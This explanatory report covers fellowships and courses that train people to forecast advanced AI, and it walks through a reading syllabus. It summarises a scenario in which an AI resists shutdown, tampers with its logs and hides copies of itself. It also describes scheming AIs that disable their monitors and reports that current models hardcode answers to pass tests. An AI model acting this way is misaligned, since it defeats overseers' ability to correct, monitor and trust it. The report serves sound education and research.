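# Training programmes for AI futurism and for forecasting advanced machine intelligence

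## What are these training programmes, and why do they exist?

Training programmes for AI futurism are fellowships, courses and reading groups that teach people to study how advanced artificial intelligence will develop, when it will arrive and what will follow. Few exist, and many are part of general AI safety programmes, which offer forecasting as one stream alongside technical research and policy. This report takes the term "AI futurism" from the *AI Futurism Reading List*, a syllabus from Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Redwood uses the term to cover the main dynamics of AI development, existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent loss) and ways to reduce that risk.

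The organisers' case for teaching AI forecasting rests on timing. MATS, a ten-week research fellowship in Berkeley with a track for strategy and forecasting, argues that people are already making key decisions about advanced AI with limited information, often before there is strong evidence or broad agreement. That is a good reason to want forecasts, but it doesn't show that a course can improve them, and several features of the subject make improvement hard to achieve and even harder to detect.

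### The subject and its neighbours

Most forecasting practice uses questions that are answered quickly. *Course Overview*, the opening chapter of the notes for a forecasting course at the University of California, Berkeley, works through a forecast, made on 17 January 2022, of how many confirmed Covid cases officials would report for 24 January. A student could look up the current count, estimate how fast it was growing, allow for a backlog in testing, and know the answer a week later. People in AI futurism use the same estimation habits on questions about machines more capable than any that now exist, where the answers may be years away.

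Machine-learning research is another neighbouring field. Its practitioners train and test present systems, and people in AI futurism use the results as evidence about systems that nobody has built. Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, separates the two in its Astra fellowship, which has one stream for empirical machine-learning work on topics such as alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and another for strategy research. The same people can do both, though. Redwood staff mentor in the empirical stream, and Redwood has also run a strategy fellowship through Astra.

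A handful of organisations produce much of what students read. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, writes long scenarios and maintains a public model of AI's future. Epoch AI measures trends. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, for example, found a speed-up on three metrics, mostly of programming and mathematics. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests leading models. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, its staff left another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 to give the public independent evaluations, and they share a Berkeley office with the AI Futures Project. Forethought studies what could follow advanced AI, including AI-enabled coups and how good the long-run future might be. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for top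 accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and compares their answers. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter probabilities on public questions, including some about the arrival of advanced AI.

### Five terms

*Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest set, centres on roughly this question: in what year would an AI company rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI? The forecasters call AI at that level a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

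*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from one stated level to a much higher one, such as the months between the first SAR and AI that can do all white-collar work. Forecasters treat the speed of takeoff separately from timelines, because someone can expect the first SAR to arrive late and takeoff to be very short, or the reverse, without contradiction.

*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance will happen. A single event can't show whether she is, so checking anyone's calibration takes many questions whose answers are known.

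A *scenario* is a concrete, dated account of one way events could go. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a well-known example. A scenario writer has to decide, for instance, what a company's rivals and government will have done by June if the company automates its research in March. The AI Futures Project says it hopes to help policymakers, AI companies and the general public make sense of what is coming, and readers can challenge a dated story more easily than a probability curve.

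In *strategic foresight*, professional futurists compare several possible futures, usually without assigning probabilities to them. A typical question is which laws a parliament could pass now that would serve the country whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) came in five years, in thirty or never. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ enough to cause problems.

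### Why the subject is hard to learn

The Berkeley course notes distinguish statistical modelling, which works from 30 or more cases, from forecasting, which works from ten or fewer. There are no past cases of AGI arriving. Forecasters usually make up for a lack of cases with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the question to supply a starting probability. For AGI, students have to choose among poor candidates, such as earlier technologies that transformed the economy, the record of earlier predictions about AI, or the last few years of AI progress. These give very different starting probabilities, and there are too few similar questions to find out which choice tends to work.

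Redwood's syllabus deliberately leaves "powerful AI" vague, using it for anything from AI that makes research labour three times as productive to AI that beats human experts at every cognitive task. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists six things that people may mean by the time remaining. They range from the time until the first system with some particular capability, through the time until human decisions no longer matter, to the time until everyone is dead. Two forecasters who expect the same future can therefore give different dates.

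Narrower milestones help, but only up to a point. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues all expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, but they give only a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both "AI in 2027" and "about even odds" would be roughly accurate summaries of that forecast. The SAR milestone also depends on what a company *would* prefer in a hypothetical choice that companies are unlikely to face in such a simple form, so informed people may well disagree about whether it has been reached.

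Forecasts about advanced AI can also take years to score. Students on the Berkeley course made forecasts every week and saw their scores on a public leaderboard, but no instructor can score a forecast about 2035 during a course. A MATS fellow who arrives in September with a view on AGI will leave in December without having learned whether it was accurate.

Fellows can watch experienced forecasters change their minds, as happened in the autumn of 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, then put SAR at 50% likely before 2029. By 10 November the whole team thought 2027 likely. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, they gave as their biggest single reason METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),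 which estimated that progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was about twice its historical rate. But Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A fellow can follow the reasoning from METR's estimate to the new date but has to take the estimate itself on trust, and METR's researchers say that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

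### A measure that ran out of tasks

The remaining difficulty is that measures of AI progress saturate. Models come to solve nearly everything in a test, and it can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that forecasters can't predict the benchmark scores of AIs in 2035, because nobody has yet written a benchmark hard enough to challenge those AIs.

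METR's *time horizon* was a way round this, and it is probably the number that students of timelines meet most often. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI six times on each task and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the AI itself usually finishes much sooner. Since the unit is human working time, METR can put a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2026 on the same chart.

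The method needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes what happened when there were too few hard tasks. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice the estimate of about six hours for the leading model two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent gain might have been very large or mostly noise.

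METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set "nearly saturated". In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. New tests followed on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Open-ended tasks leave more room to measure stronger models, but someone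 has to judge the answers.

Even a well-measured time horizon may not be the quantity a forecaster wants. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues concede that they don't know what time horizon would correspond to AI that replaces a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to calculate that AI succeeds 80% of the time at real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own adjustment) and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons that others infer from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap depends on whose time is counted. METR times contractors who are new to each task, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

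*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay of August 2026, argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. METR's chart gives equal height to a doubling from five minutes to ten minutes and a doubling from five hours to ten hours. A student who extrapolates the line is assuming that these are equal steps in ability.

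### Four kinds of training

Organisers offer four kinds of training, and each suits a different idea of what a newcomer lacks.

University courses in forecasting give students practice. The instructors of the Berkeley course, for example, say it aims to teach "the skills needed to be a successful forecaster", whatever the subject, and they tell students to approach forecasting as a sport. The course's strength is quick feedback, which students lose when they turn to questions about AGI.

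Strategic foresight courses are broader and put less weight on numbers. In July 2025 the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, launched a series called *Desafío IAG* ("the AGI challenge") with Fundación Ética Visionaria and other partners. The organisers describe its subject as the "ethical, legal, and human implications" of AI, and they centre it on foresight and global responsibility. Some sessions have less to do with AGI than the name suggests. The Millennium Project's *New dates for the International course on AGI challenge* (2026) lists 2026 talks on biological immortality, Finland's foresight institutions and foresight in the Lithuanian legislature.

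Reading-based courses are based on the view that newcomers need to know the field's existing arguments before adding to them. One example is Redwood's reading list, whose compiler wanted to pass on the concepts and hypotheses that Redwood's staff regularly use. The compiler asks readers to consider whether they agree and how the predictions have fared since. The compiler also calls the selection "opinionated", which is fair, since students who learn from it learn one organisation's view of the subject.

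Redwood first used that list in a reading group for its fellows at Astra, so one person can do two kinds of training at once. In a mentored fellowship, the trainee works on a research project under someone already in the field for some months, usually with a stipend. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* gives the purpose as research projects "to reduce catastrophic risks from AI", and forecasting is one of several ways to do that. In the Strategy and Forecasting track at MATS, a forecast can be the end product, since fellows are expected to produce something concrete, such as a forecasting report, a scenario or a policy memo.

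## Which fellowships train people in this work, and how do they run?

The Astra and MATS fellowships offer newcomers the best chance of working with professional AI forecasters. However, both are general AI safety programmes, and forecasters are a minority of the mentors in each.

Older programmes also paid newcomers to think about advanced AI, mostly with other aims. The Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, housed a group of summer fellows in 2009 and then took visiting fellows throughout the year. Fellows learned by helping with papers and other projects meant to reduce existential risk. From 2015, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality trained summer fellows for mathematical research on alignment. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened its Research Scholars Programme in 2018. Scholars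 received a salary for two years and had wide freedom to choose which questions about humanity's long-run future to study, so they mostly practised choosing problems.

Scenario writing reached the fellowships by another route. Daniel Kokotajlo went from graduate school in 2019 to AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast AI, where he took part in a workshop on writing short accounts of possible futures. He told the writer Jasmine Sun that his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, probably began there. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year later, and he couldn't speculate freely in public while he worked there. The sequel he had promised, about 2027 and beyond, didn't appear.

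### Astra's first cohort and the origin of *AI 2027*

Constellation offered about 20 places in the first round of Astra, which ran in Berkeley from 8 January to 1 April 2024. It paid a stipend and covered housing and travel. Forecasting was not an obvious reason to apply. One reader commenting on Constellation's announcement thought that most of the advisers worked on interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) or on evaluations and demonstrations, but said this might be wrong. Another asked how Astra differed from MATS and was told that the main differences were the advisers and the location, though four people were advising in both programmes.

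Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean were in that first cohort and worked with Kokotajlo, who didn't break with OpenAI until mid-2024. In a statement on Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page, they say the scenario they started during the fellowship eventually became *AI 2027*, and that they later co-founded the AI Futures Project.

In *50*, the fiftieth episode of Filan's podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that he wrote a first draft in early 2024, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit". Thomas Larsen joined around mid-year, and work continued for about nine more months. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level story, and Dean, working part-time, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. Astra's first round lasted three months, so it covered roughly the first draft of a project that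 took more than a year.

This case is little evidence of whether Astra can teach someone who has never forecast AI to do it well. Lifland already had experience. By his own account, he had learned by reviewing other people's work, including Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, and by the time *AI 2027* came out he ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, an American research institute. Kokotajlo had been meaning to write the sequel since 2021. Astra did introduce them as collaborators and give the fellows a few funded months to get started, which may well have been decisive.

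### Astra's strategy fellowships

Redwood Research later ran its own strategy fellowship through Astra, probably in the first half of 2026, since the resulting reading list includes an item from May of that year. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly run safety fellowships with Constellation for empirical work, and three of their employees take part as listed Constellation mentors through those fellowships.

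The Strategy and Governance stream that began in September 2026 is larger, with more than 25 mentors, and lasts five months, to February 2027. Constellation says it created the stream because the organisations in its building kept reporting a shortage of people who could think strategically and act without waiting for instructions. They found that even candidates from established AI safety programmes often fell short.

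Constellation planned to choose fellows from roughly three groups:

- people with several years of full-time work in AI safety who want to take on a poorly defined problem, such as how to govern a world that already has AGI;
- junior people who have shown strategic thinking but have little full-time experience, including former MATS fellows;
- mid-career professionals from fields such as policy, national security and law who already have some exposure to AI safety.

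Applicants in the first group can take an independent route, with no mentor and direct support from Constellation's staff. Constellation expects only a few fellows to do this and says it sets a high bar. The subjects it most wants them to study include how to prevent concentration of power and how to get AI strategy adopted in governments and AI companies. It also lists exploring scenarios for better futures, which is about the closest subject on the list to forecasting.

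The application takes about half an hour. Applicants send a résumé and at least two references, and Constellation encourages them to include a referee from its network if they can. It also strongly recommends writing samples. After a first screening, mentors set their own tests or ask for more writing, and Constellation checks referrals. Interviews come last. Applicants without contacts in Berkeley are at some disadvantage, although the rules don't exclude them. The wider Astra programme requires no previous experience in AI safety, but this stream expects some.

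Fellows work full-time for five months and receive $8,400 a month ($42,000 in total), plus $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences. Each has separate weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager. Most work in Constellation's offices, though fellows based in Britain can use a second site in London. Constellation counts more than 300 visits a week from people in the field, and fellows can join seminars, shared meals and tabletop exercises. It also plans exercises in which fellows test a strategy against the real incentives of policymakers and AI companies.

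Most Astra fellows work on whatever their mentor is researching, so how much forecasting they do depends heavily on the mentor. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors listed on Constellation's website, 13 work at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, four work at the AI Futures Project, and several others come from policy institutes. Someone who hopes to build a model of AI timelines therefore needs one of a small number of places. A fellow can also do well without making any forecasts. Joe Kwon, for example, used his time at Astra to write a research agenda on secretly loyal AIs, which are systems that covertly serve the interests of one person or group.

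### The Strategy and Forecasting track at MATS

One of MATS's seven tracks, Strategy and Forecasting, includes much besides forecasting. MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* describes eight streams, and forecasting is clearly the main focus of two. One belongs to the AI Futures Project. Fellows in the other can work on forecasting, on using language models to model the world, or on ways to help groups coordinate, with help from Metaculus where appropriate.

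Elsewhere in the track, fellows might study how the US Congress could oversee an executive branch that AI has made much faster, or how people could gradually lose economic power as machines take over their work. In another stream, fellows extend the theory of how political institutions behave to a world where machine minds compete with humans. Its mentors would like someone resembling the economists Robin Hanson or David Friedman. A fellow could answer all these questions about the future of AI without stating a probability, so "strategy" describes the work better than "forecasting" does.

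Applicants to MATS choose tracks and then particular streams, and MATS matches fellows to mentors by fit. Mentors vary in how much of the project they decide. Some talk through ideas with the fellow and choose a project together. In the stream on economic disempowerment, applicants either sharpen one of three proposals or bring their own. Fellows in that stream have two half-hour meetings a week and must show the mentors a piece of work every week. Another stream has one half-hour meeting a week by default, with messages in between. MATS expects a finished product by the end, which can be a peer-reviewed paper, report, scenario or memo. The intended readers include AI companies' policy teams, national security analysts and funders.

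Programme length and pay change from one round to the next. MATS's Autumn 2026 programme ran for 10 weeks in Berkeley and London and paid fellows $5,000 a month. For winter 2027, MATS has gone back to 12 weeks and raised the stipend to $6,400 a month. Fellows on non-technical tracks can also spend up to $8,000 a month on computing. MATS's stipends look lower than Astra's, but MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel.

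### What the AI Futures Project asks of its fellows

MATS's *AI Governance & Strategy* page from an earlier round lists Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project as the mentors of a stream. Their colleagues Dean and Larsen, both former Astra fellows, have since joined them and now also train fellows at Astra.

MATS's *AI Futures Project* page for winter 2027 lists four kinds of work. Fellows can write scenarios that branch off from *AI 2027* or from *AI 2040*, a later scenario in which the team sets out what it thinks governments should do. They can also improve the policy ideas in *AI 2040*, or work on the team's models of the economy, computing power, timelines and takeoff. The mentors are open to other strategy questions too, such as how bad a concentration of human power would be compared with an AI takeover. The winter 2026 page gave more space to tabletop exercises and to a menu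 of policies for the period just after AGI. The modelling work is new to the list and is probably the part of the stream that best fits the word "forecasting", since a fellow who changes a parameter in a timelines model can immediately see how the forecast date changes.

The mentors want people who reason and write well, learn quickly, can do research on their own and are excited about the subject. For winter 2026 they also preferred, but did not require, substantial knowledge of a relevant field and of AGI and existential risk. Neither year's criteria include a record of accurate forecasts. That may be sensible for scenario work, which relies heavily on imagination and clear prose, but it means the stream doesn't select for the accuracy that a forecasting tournament would measure.

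Lifland's advice to beginners explains why so many of these projects start from existing work. He told Filan that newcomers should read something and then write a criticism of it or develop a point it left undeveloped. For people interested in timelines, he suggested finding the parameter that the AI Futures Project has estimated worst and writing up why. He also wanted more of this work because he was disappointed by how few good pieces had built on *AI 2027*, which drew much more attention than he had expected. The alternative scenarios that people sent in were less exciting than the team had hoped, and a fellowship stream is one way to get better ones.

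AI futurism is a smaller part of Redwood's own stream at MATS. MATS's *Redwood Research* page lists it as one of five focus areas, alongside technical subjects such as AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Six of the 11 mentors list forecasting and strategy among their interests. But Redwood wants fellows who can run machine-learning experiments quickly, and it assigns projects by default, so an applicant can't count on spending the fellowship on futurism. Forethought has also offered a MATS stream. Its listed mentors include Davidson, whose takeoff model Lifland once reviewed, and each fellow meets a primary mentor once a week.

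Some of the training happens outside the mentored project. In the winter of 2023–24 MATS ran weekly discussion groups on AI safety strategy, where fellows spent an hour to an hour and a half on one disputed question. Reviewers had found that the previous summer's fellows were much better at writing concrete research plans than at explaining how their research would do any good. Lens Academy claims in *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures* that the strategic reasoning taught in its course on forecasting and shaping AI's future "isn't taught in fellowships". Lens Academy has an interest in saying so because it is recruiting for the course, and the MATS discussion groups and Redwood's reading group both count against such a broad claim. But the complaint has some merit, since Constellation gave much the same reason for starting its new stream.

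### From application to finished scenario

For the summer 2026 round, MATS applicants spent one or two hours on a general form, due on 18 January. Between late January and March, those who advanced went through a mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews that depended on the mentors they had chosen. Offers went out from mid-March to early April. MATS says most fellows spend the early weeks of the fellowship scoping a project with their mentor, and often refine or rethink the idea they came with.

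Steven Veld, for example, joined MATS as a fellow with the AI Futures Project. His main work there was *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a scenario of about 6,000 words that branches off from *AI 2027*. AI Frontiers' *Steven Veld* page describes him as a computer science student at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has also worked on biosecurity and compute governance (the regulation of AI through the chips it needs).

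In the original story, OpenBrain, an American company, is well ahead of its domestic rivals. It discovers that its best model, Agent-4, has goals of its own, and in one of the two endings it shuts the model down. Veld instead gave OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind and supposed that Agent-4 would resist being shut down. He kept the original dates so that readers could see the effect of these changes. He notes that 2027 was not the team's median forecast for superhuman AI when he wrote, though it had been their single most likely year when they published *AI 2027*.

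The two changes lead to a very different story. Agent-4 expects its developers to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and then forms an alliance with China's leading AI. When a memo about its behaviour leaks, the US government has Agent-4 and a competitor's model test each other's alignment. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs, but the president orders OpenBrain to terminate it. He couldn't risk this if OpenBrain were alone at the front, but another American company has a model that looks more trustworthy. He then forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to that company. By then, Agent-4 has hidden copies of itself in data centres around the world.

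The scenario's most useful idea is probably that a close race can give a government another company to turn to. A close race is more often worrying, because each company fears losing its place if it slows down, and Veld's story includes that pressure too. Besides his two main changes to *AI 2027*, he also made alignment slightly easier, the government somewhat more competent and AI more persuasive. This makes the two scenarios harder to compare, since any of these changes might explain part of the difference. One reader objected that the story relies on unstated assumptions about how AIs, rather than the companies that own them, come to control resources. Another replied that this would happen once an AI had enough military force on its side to stop anyone from taking the resources back.

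Nobody can score Veld's scenario, because he attached no probability to the story as a whole and half of its premises may never hold. But he could get criticism from people who know the subject. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project helped shape the scenario, another collaborator helped him conceive it, and seven more people commented, including Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. The project published it on its own blog as *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* This gave Veld, an undergraduate, the readership of *AI 2027*, which is probably worth more than the stipend to someone who wants to write about AI's future.

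Ten or twelve weeks is short for work of this kind. According to AI Frontiers, Veld was at MATS before a 2025 policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The introduction to his scenario refers to the situation "at the start of 2026", so he must have finished it well after his main MATS fellowship ended. MATS allows for longer projects through a funded extension of six to twelve months, and says about three-quarters of its fellows continue into it.

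### Fellowships where forecasting is marginal

People who forecast AI have also held several other fellowships, but forecasting is a small part of what these offer. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and IAPS mainly train people in governance and policy research. Dean and Veld both held fellowships at IAPS, where Veld worked on engagement with Congress. ERA and Pivotal cover AI safety more generally, and Constellation mentions both as places where a mid-career applicant to Astra might first have encountered AI safety.

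| Programme | Length | Place | Pay | Share of forecasting work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, strategy stream, 2026–27 | 5 months | Berkeley, with a second site in London | $8,400 a month | Minor; 4 of 34 listed mentors are from the AI Futures Project |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | Berkeley and London | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | Central to 2 of 8 streams in one of 7 tracks |
| GovAI | About 3 months | London | Stipend, varying by round | Small; mostly AI governance |
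| IAPS | About 3 months | Washington, D.C., or remote | Stipend, varying by round | Small; mostly AI policy |
| ERA | About 2 months | Cambridge, England | Stipend, varying by round | Small; technical safety and governance |
| Pivotal | About 2 months | London | Stipend, varying by round | Small; technical safety and governance |
| ITAM AI Futures Fellowship, 2024 | 8 weeks | Mexico City | None advertised for fellows; $1,000 for mentors | Marginal, despite the name |

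The last of these, the AI Futures Fellowship, has the most misleading name. It brought students and early-career researchers to the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a university in Mexico City, in January and February 2024. Each fellow agreed a project with a mentor, who gave about an hour a week and could work remotely. Most were to write a research report on a specific problem, though a fellow could instead study a topic and summarise it. The organisers' example topics were interpretability, global race dynamics and compute governance. Only race dynamics is directly about how AI's future will unfold, and a fellow could have written about that, too, without forecasting anything.

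## What does an AI futurism syllabus contain?

Most people who want to learn this subject won't get a place at Astra or MATS, but anyone can read the list that Redwood Research used with its Astra fellows. It has four core weeks, each with less than eight hours of reading, and an extended section for reference. The core weeks cover timelines and takeoff, takeover by misaligned AI, AI control, and governance and strategy.

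Redwood advises people with only an hour for a week's topic to start with the starred items, and those with more time to finish the "recommended" readings before any "optional" ones. Each week also has key questions, and the first two weeks have exercises, which Redwood suggests for discussion groups.

The compiler doesn't claim the list is comprehensive. Topics were chosen either because they matter for understanding AI risks or because Redwood works on them, which probably explains why there is a full week on control but no week on employment. In Week 1, "Timelines / takeoff modeling", students compare published models of how soon and how fast AI will advance.

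### What might motivate a powerful AI

Week 2 covers what powerful AIs would be trying to do. One of its two starred readings introduces the "behavioral selection model", which the same author explains further in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well. Patterns of thinking that produce high-scoring behaviour therefore tend to survive training, and they then drive what the AI does when people use it. To predict an AI's motives, the author asks which patterns would make the AI act in ways that lead training to preserve them.

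Several quite different patterns would pass this test:

- A *fitness-seeker* aims at being selected, or at something closely tied to it, such as a high reward, for its own sake.
- A *schemer* has some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and tries to get through training because it will have more power to pursue that goal afterwards.
- A *kludge* has a jumble of narrower aims that happened to score well in training, such as telling users what they want to hear.

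If developers ask an AI for a program and score the result with automated tests, a schemer, a fitness-seeker and a kludge might all write code that passes the tests without doing the job. The developers therefore can't tell from this behaviour which kind of AI they have. Later, a capable schemer might disable the systems that monitor it or tamper with the training of its successors, while a capable fitness-seeker might find new and harmful ways to get its reward. A kludge is less likely to pursue any strategy very unlike what it did in training.

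Students also read Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which says that current AIs routinely cheat to score well, for example by writing the expected answers into their code or playing down problems. It describes this behaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking. The cheating is weaker evidence of fitness-seeking than it may seem, because the behavioral selection model predicts that an AI with a kludge of motivations would cheat in the same way.

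The model also ignores what happens when an AI reflects on its own aims. Its author admits that this is a large gap and thinks such reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. Natural selection left people with differing appetites for status and risk, but much of what they want comes from their culture. If AIs come to remember more and communicate more with each other, their motives may likewise keep changing after developers release them, and the training process would then be a poorer guide to those motives.

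### Putting a number on scheming

The other starred reading is the summary of *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long report on whether advanced AIs will perform well in training in order to gain power later.

His main reason for concern is roughly that far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than would lead it to do equally well in training without scheming. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do well. Training might therefore produce a schemer, and developers would struggle to notice, since it would behave well on any test meant to reveal its motives.

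Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt this. Scheming may not work. In the most common story, the AI performs well so that training won't change its goals, but training keeps adjusting the AI and may change them anyway. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, since the AI has to work out why it should cooperate and watch for chances to stop. If that reasoning hurts its performance, training will tend to select against scheming. Carlsmith considers this kind of pressure especially important, because we can learn little from counting possible goals if training strongly favours some over others.

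He puts the probability of scheming at about 25%. This estimate applies only to AIs that are somewhat better than humans, pursue goals coherently, understand their own situation, and were trained with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

In Redwood's exercise, students estimate the probability of scheming twice, once from the arguments in the report alone and once all things considered. A student might find that the arguments support 40% but settle on 20% overall, because people she trusts disagree or because she suspects that any long argument about AIs nobody has built contains a mistake.

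Students will see more easily where they disagree if they split the estimate into steps. Carlsmith identifies three requirements for scheming, and he also assumes in his 25% estimate that the AI pursues goals coherently, so there are four steps. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| The AI pursues goals coherently | 80% |
| Given that, it understands that it is in training and how training works | 80% |
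| Given both, it has goals that extend beyond the period over which training pushes it to perform | 50% |
| Given all of the above, it performs well in training largely to gain power | 50% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 16% chance of scheming (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16). The last two steps alone give 25%, the same as Carlsmith's figure, which is conditional on the first two. A student who quotes 25% as the chance that any advanced AI will scheme has left out the first two steps.

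Small errors at each step produce a large error in the product. If all four probabilities should have been ten points higher, the product is 29%, and if they should all have been ten points lower, it is 8%. Errors that most people would think minor therefore produce a nearly fourfold range. Raising 50% to 60% increases the product by a fifth, and raising 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth, so making each change twice multiplies the product by 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.125 × 1.125, or about 1.8.

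If the errors at the four steps are independent, they partly cancel. With an error of about ten points at each step, the product would typically be off by about a third, giving a range of roughly 11% to 21%. But one person's errors probably aren't independent. Someone who is too quick to think of AIs as agents with plans is likely to set all four probabilities too high.

Students can also forget the word "given", which makes each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps. By these numbers, the unconditional chance that an AI performs well in order to gain power is 16%, which already includes the chance of passing the earlier steps. A student who enters 16% as the fourth step counts the first three steps twice and gets about 5%.

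Another mistake is to consider only one route to scheming. Besides protecting its goals, an AI might scheme because it expects to coordinate with other AIs, or because later AIs will have goals close enough to its own. Carlsmith finds several of these alternatives speculative, but they do add some probability. A student who considers only goal protection and lowers the last step to 40% will get 13%.

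Carlsmith used a longer chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. A forecaster who overestimates each of the six probabilities by a fifth will get an answer about three times too high. Splitting an estimate can still be worthwhile, since a single overall guess can hide the same mistakes, but a student should compare the product with her overall guess and, if they are far apart, work out which one she believes.

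Redwood Research arranges part of week 2's optional reading along a similar chain, from the probability of misalignment through scheming to AI takeover. The list includes a rebuttal of the counting argument that is worth reading before settling on a probability.

### Control, companies and states

Week 3 is about AI control, including the main threats, ways to guard against them, and what should follow once control is no longer enough.

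In week 4, students ask how AI companies will decide what to build and release, who inside them will have influence, and how much governments will affect those decisions. They then ask how powerful states will respond to advanced AI, and what will happen within and between those states. Redwood Research words the main questions as "should/will", so students have to both recommend and predict. A student might think that a company with a six-month lead should spend all of it on safety but expect it to spend two weeks. A good plan has to work even if the company spends only those two weeks.

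One of the starred readings offers four plans for different levels of political will. On companies, students read a scenario in which a chief executive takes over, the two endings of *AI 2027*, and a five-minute piece called *Ten people on the inside*. The readings on states cover whether the United States should launch a Manhattan Project for AGI, how states might deter each other from building superintelligence, and New York's law on frontier AI.

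Several readings on China make claims that are easier to check. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and an article argues that China's 2017 AI plan did not include a goal of building AGI. These readings are useful because a student's view of how the US should act may depend heavily on how far behind she thinks China is and what she thinks its government wants.

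Redwood is "significantly less confident" in its recommendations for this week. Some of them, such as the summary of the Trump administration's first year in science and technology, will also soon be out of date.

### How Lens Academy turned the list into a course

Redwood's reading list doesn't come with discussion partners, and one reader asked for some, for a Zoom study group or a *havruta*, the Jewish practice of studying a text in pairs. In August 2026, Lens Academy began offering something similar, a free online course adapted from the list. Students could take it in five days, or over six weeks at about five hours a week. The six-week version takes about 30 hours in total, close to the upper limit of 32 for Redwood's core weeks.

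The course aims to help students get better at forecasting timelines and takeoff speeds, analyse how powerful AI might take over, and examine strategies for preventing takeover and human extinction. These aims follow the order of Redwood's list fairly closely. Lens Academy calls the course advanced, but it has no application process. It is meant for people who work on AI safety but not on strategy, fellows on other programmes, and people who have just finished an introductory course. Lens Academy warned that the course was new and would have rough edges.

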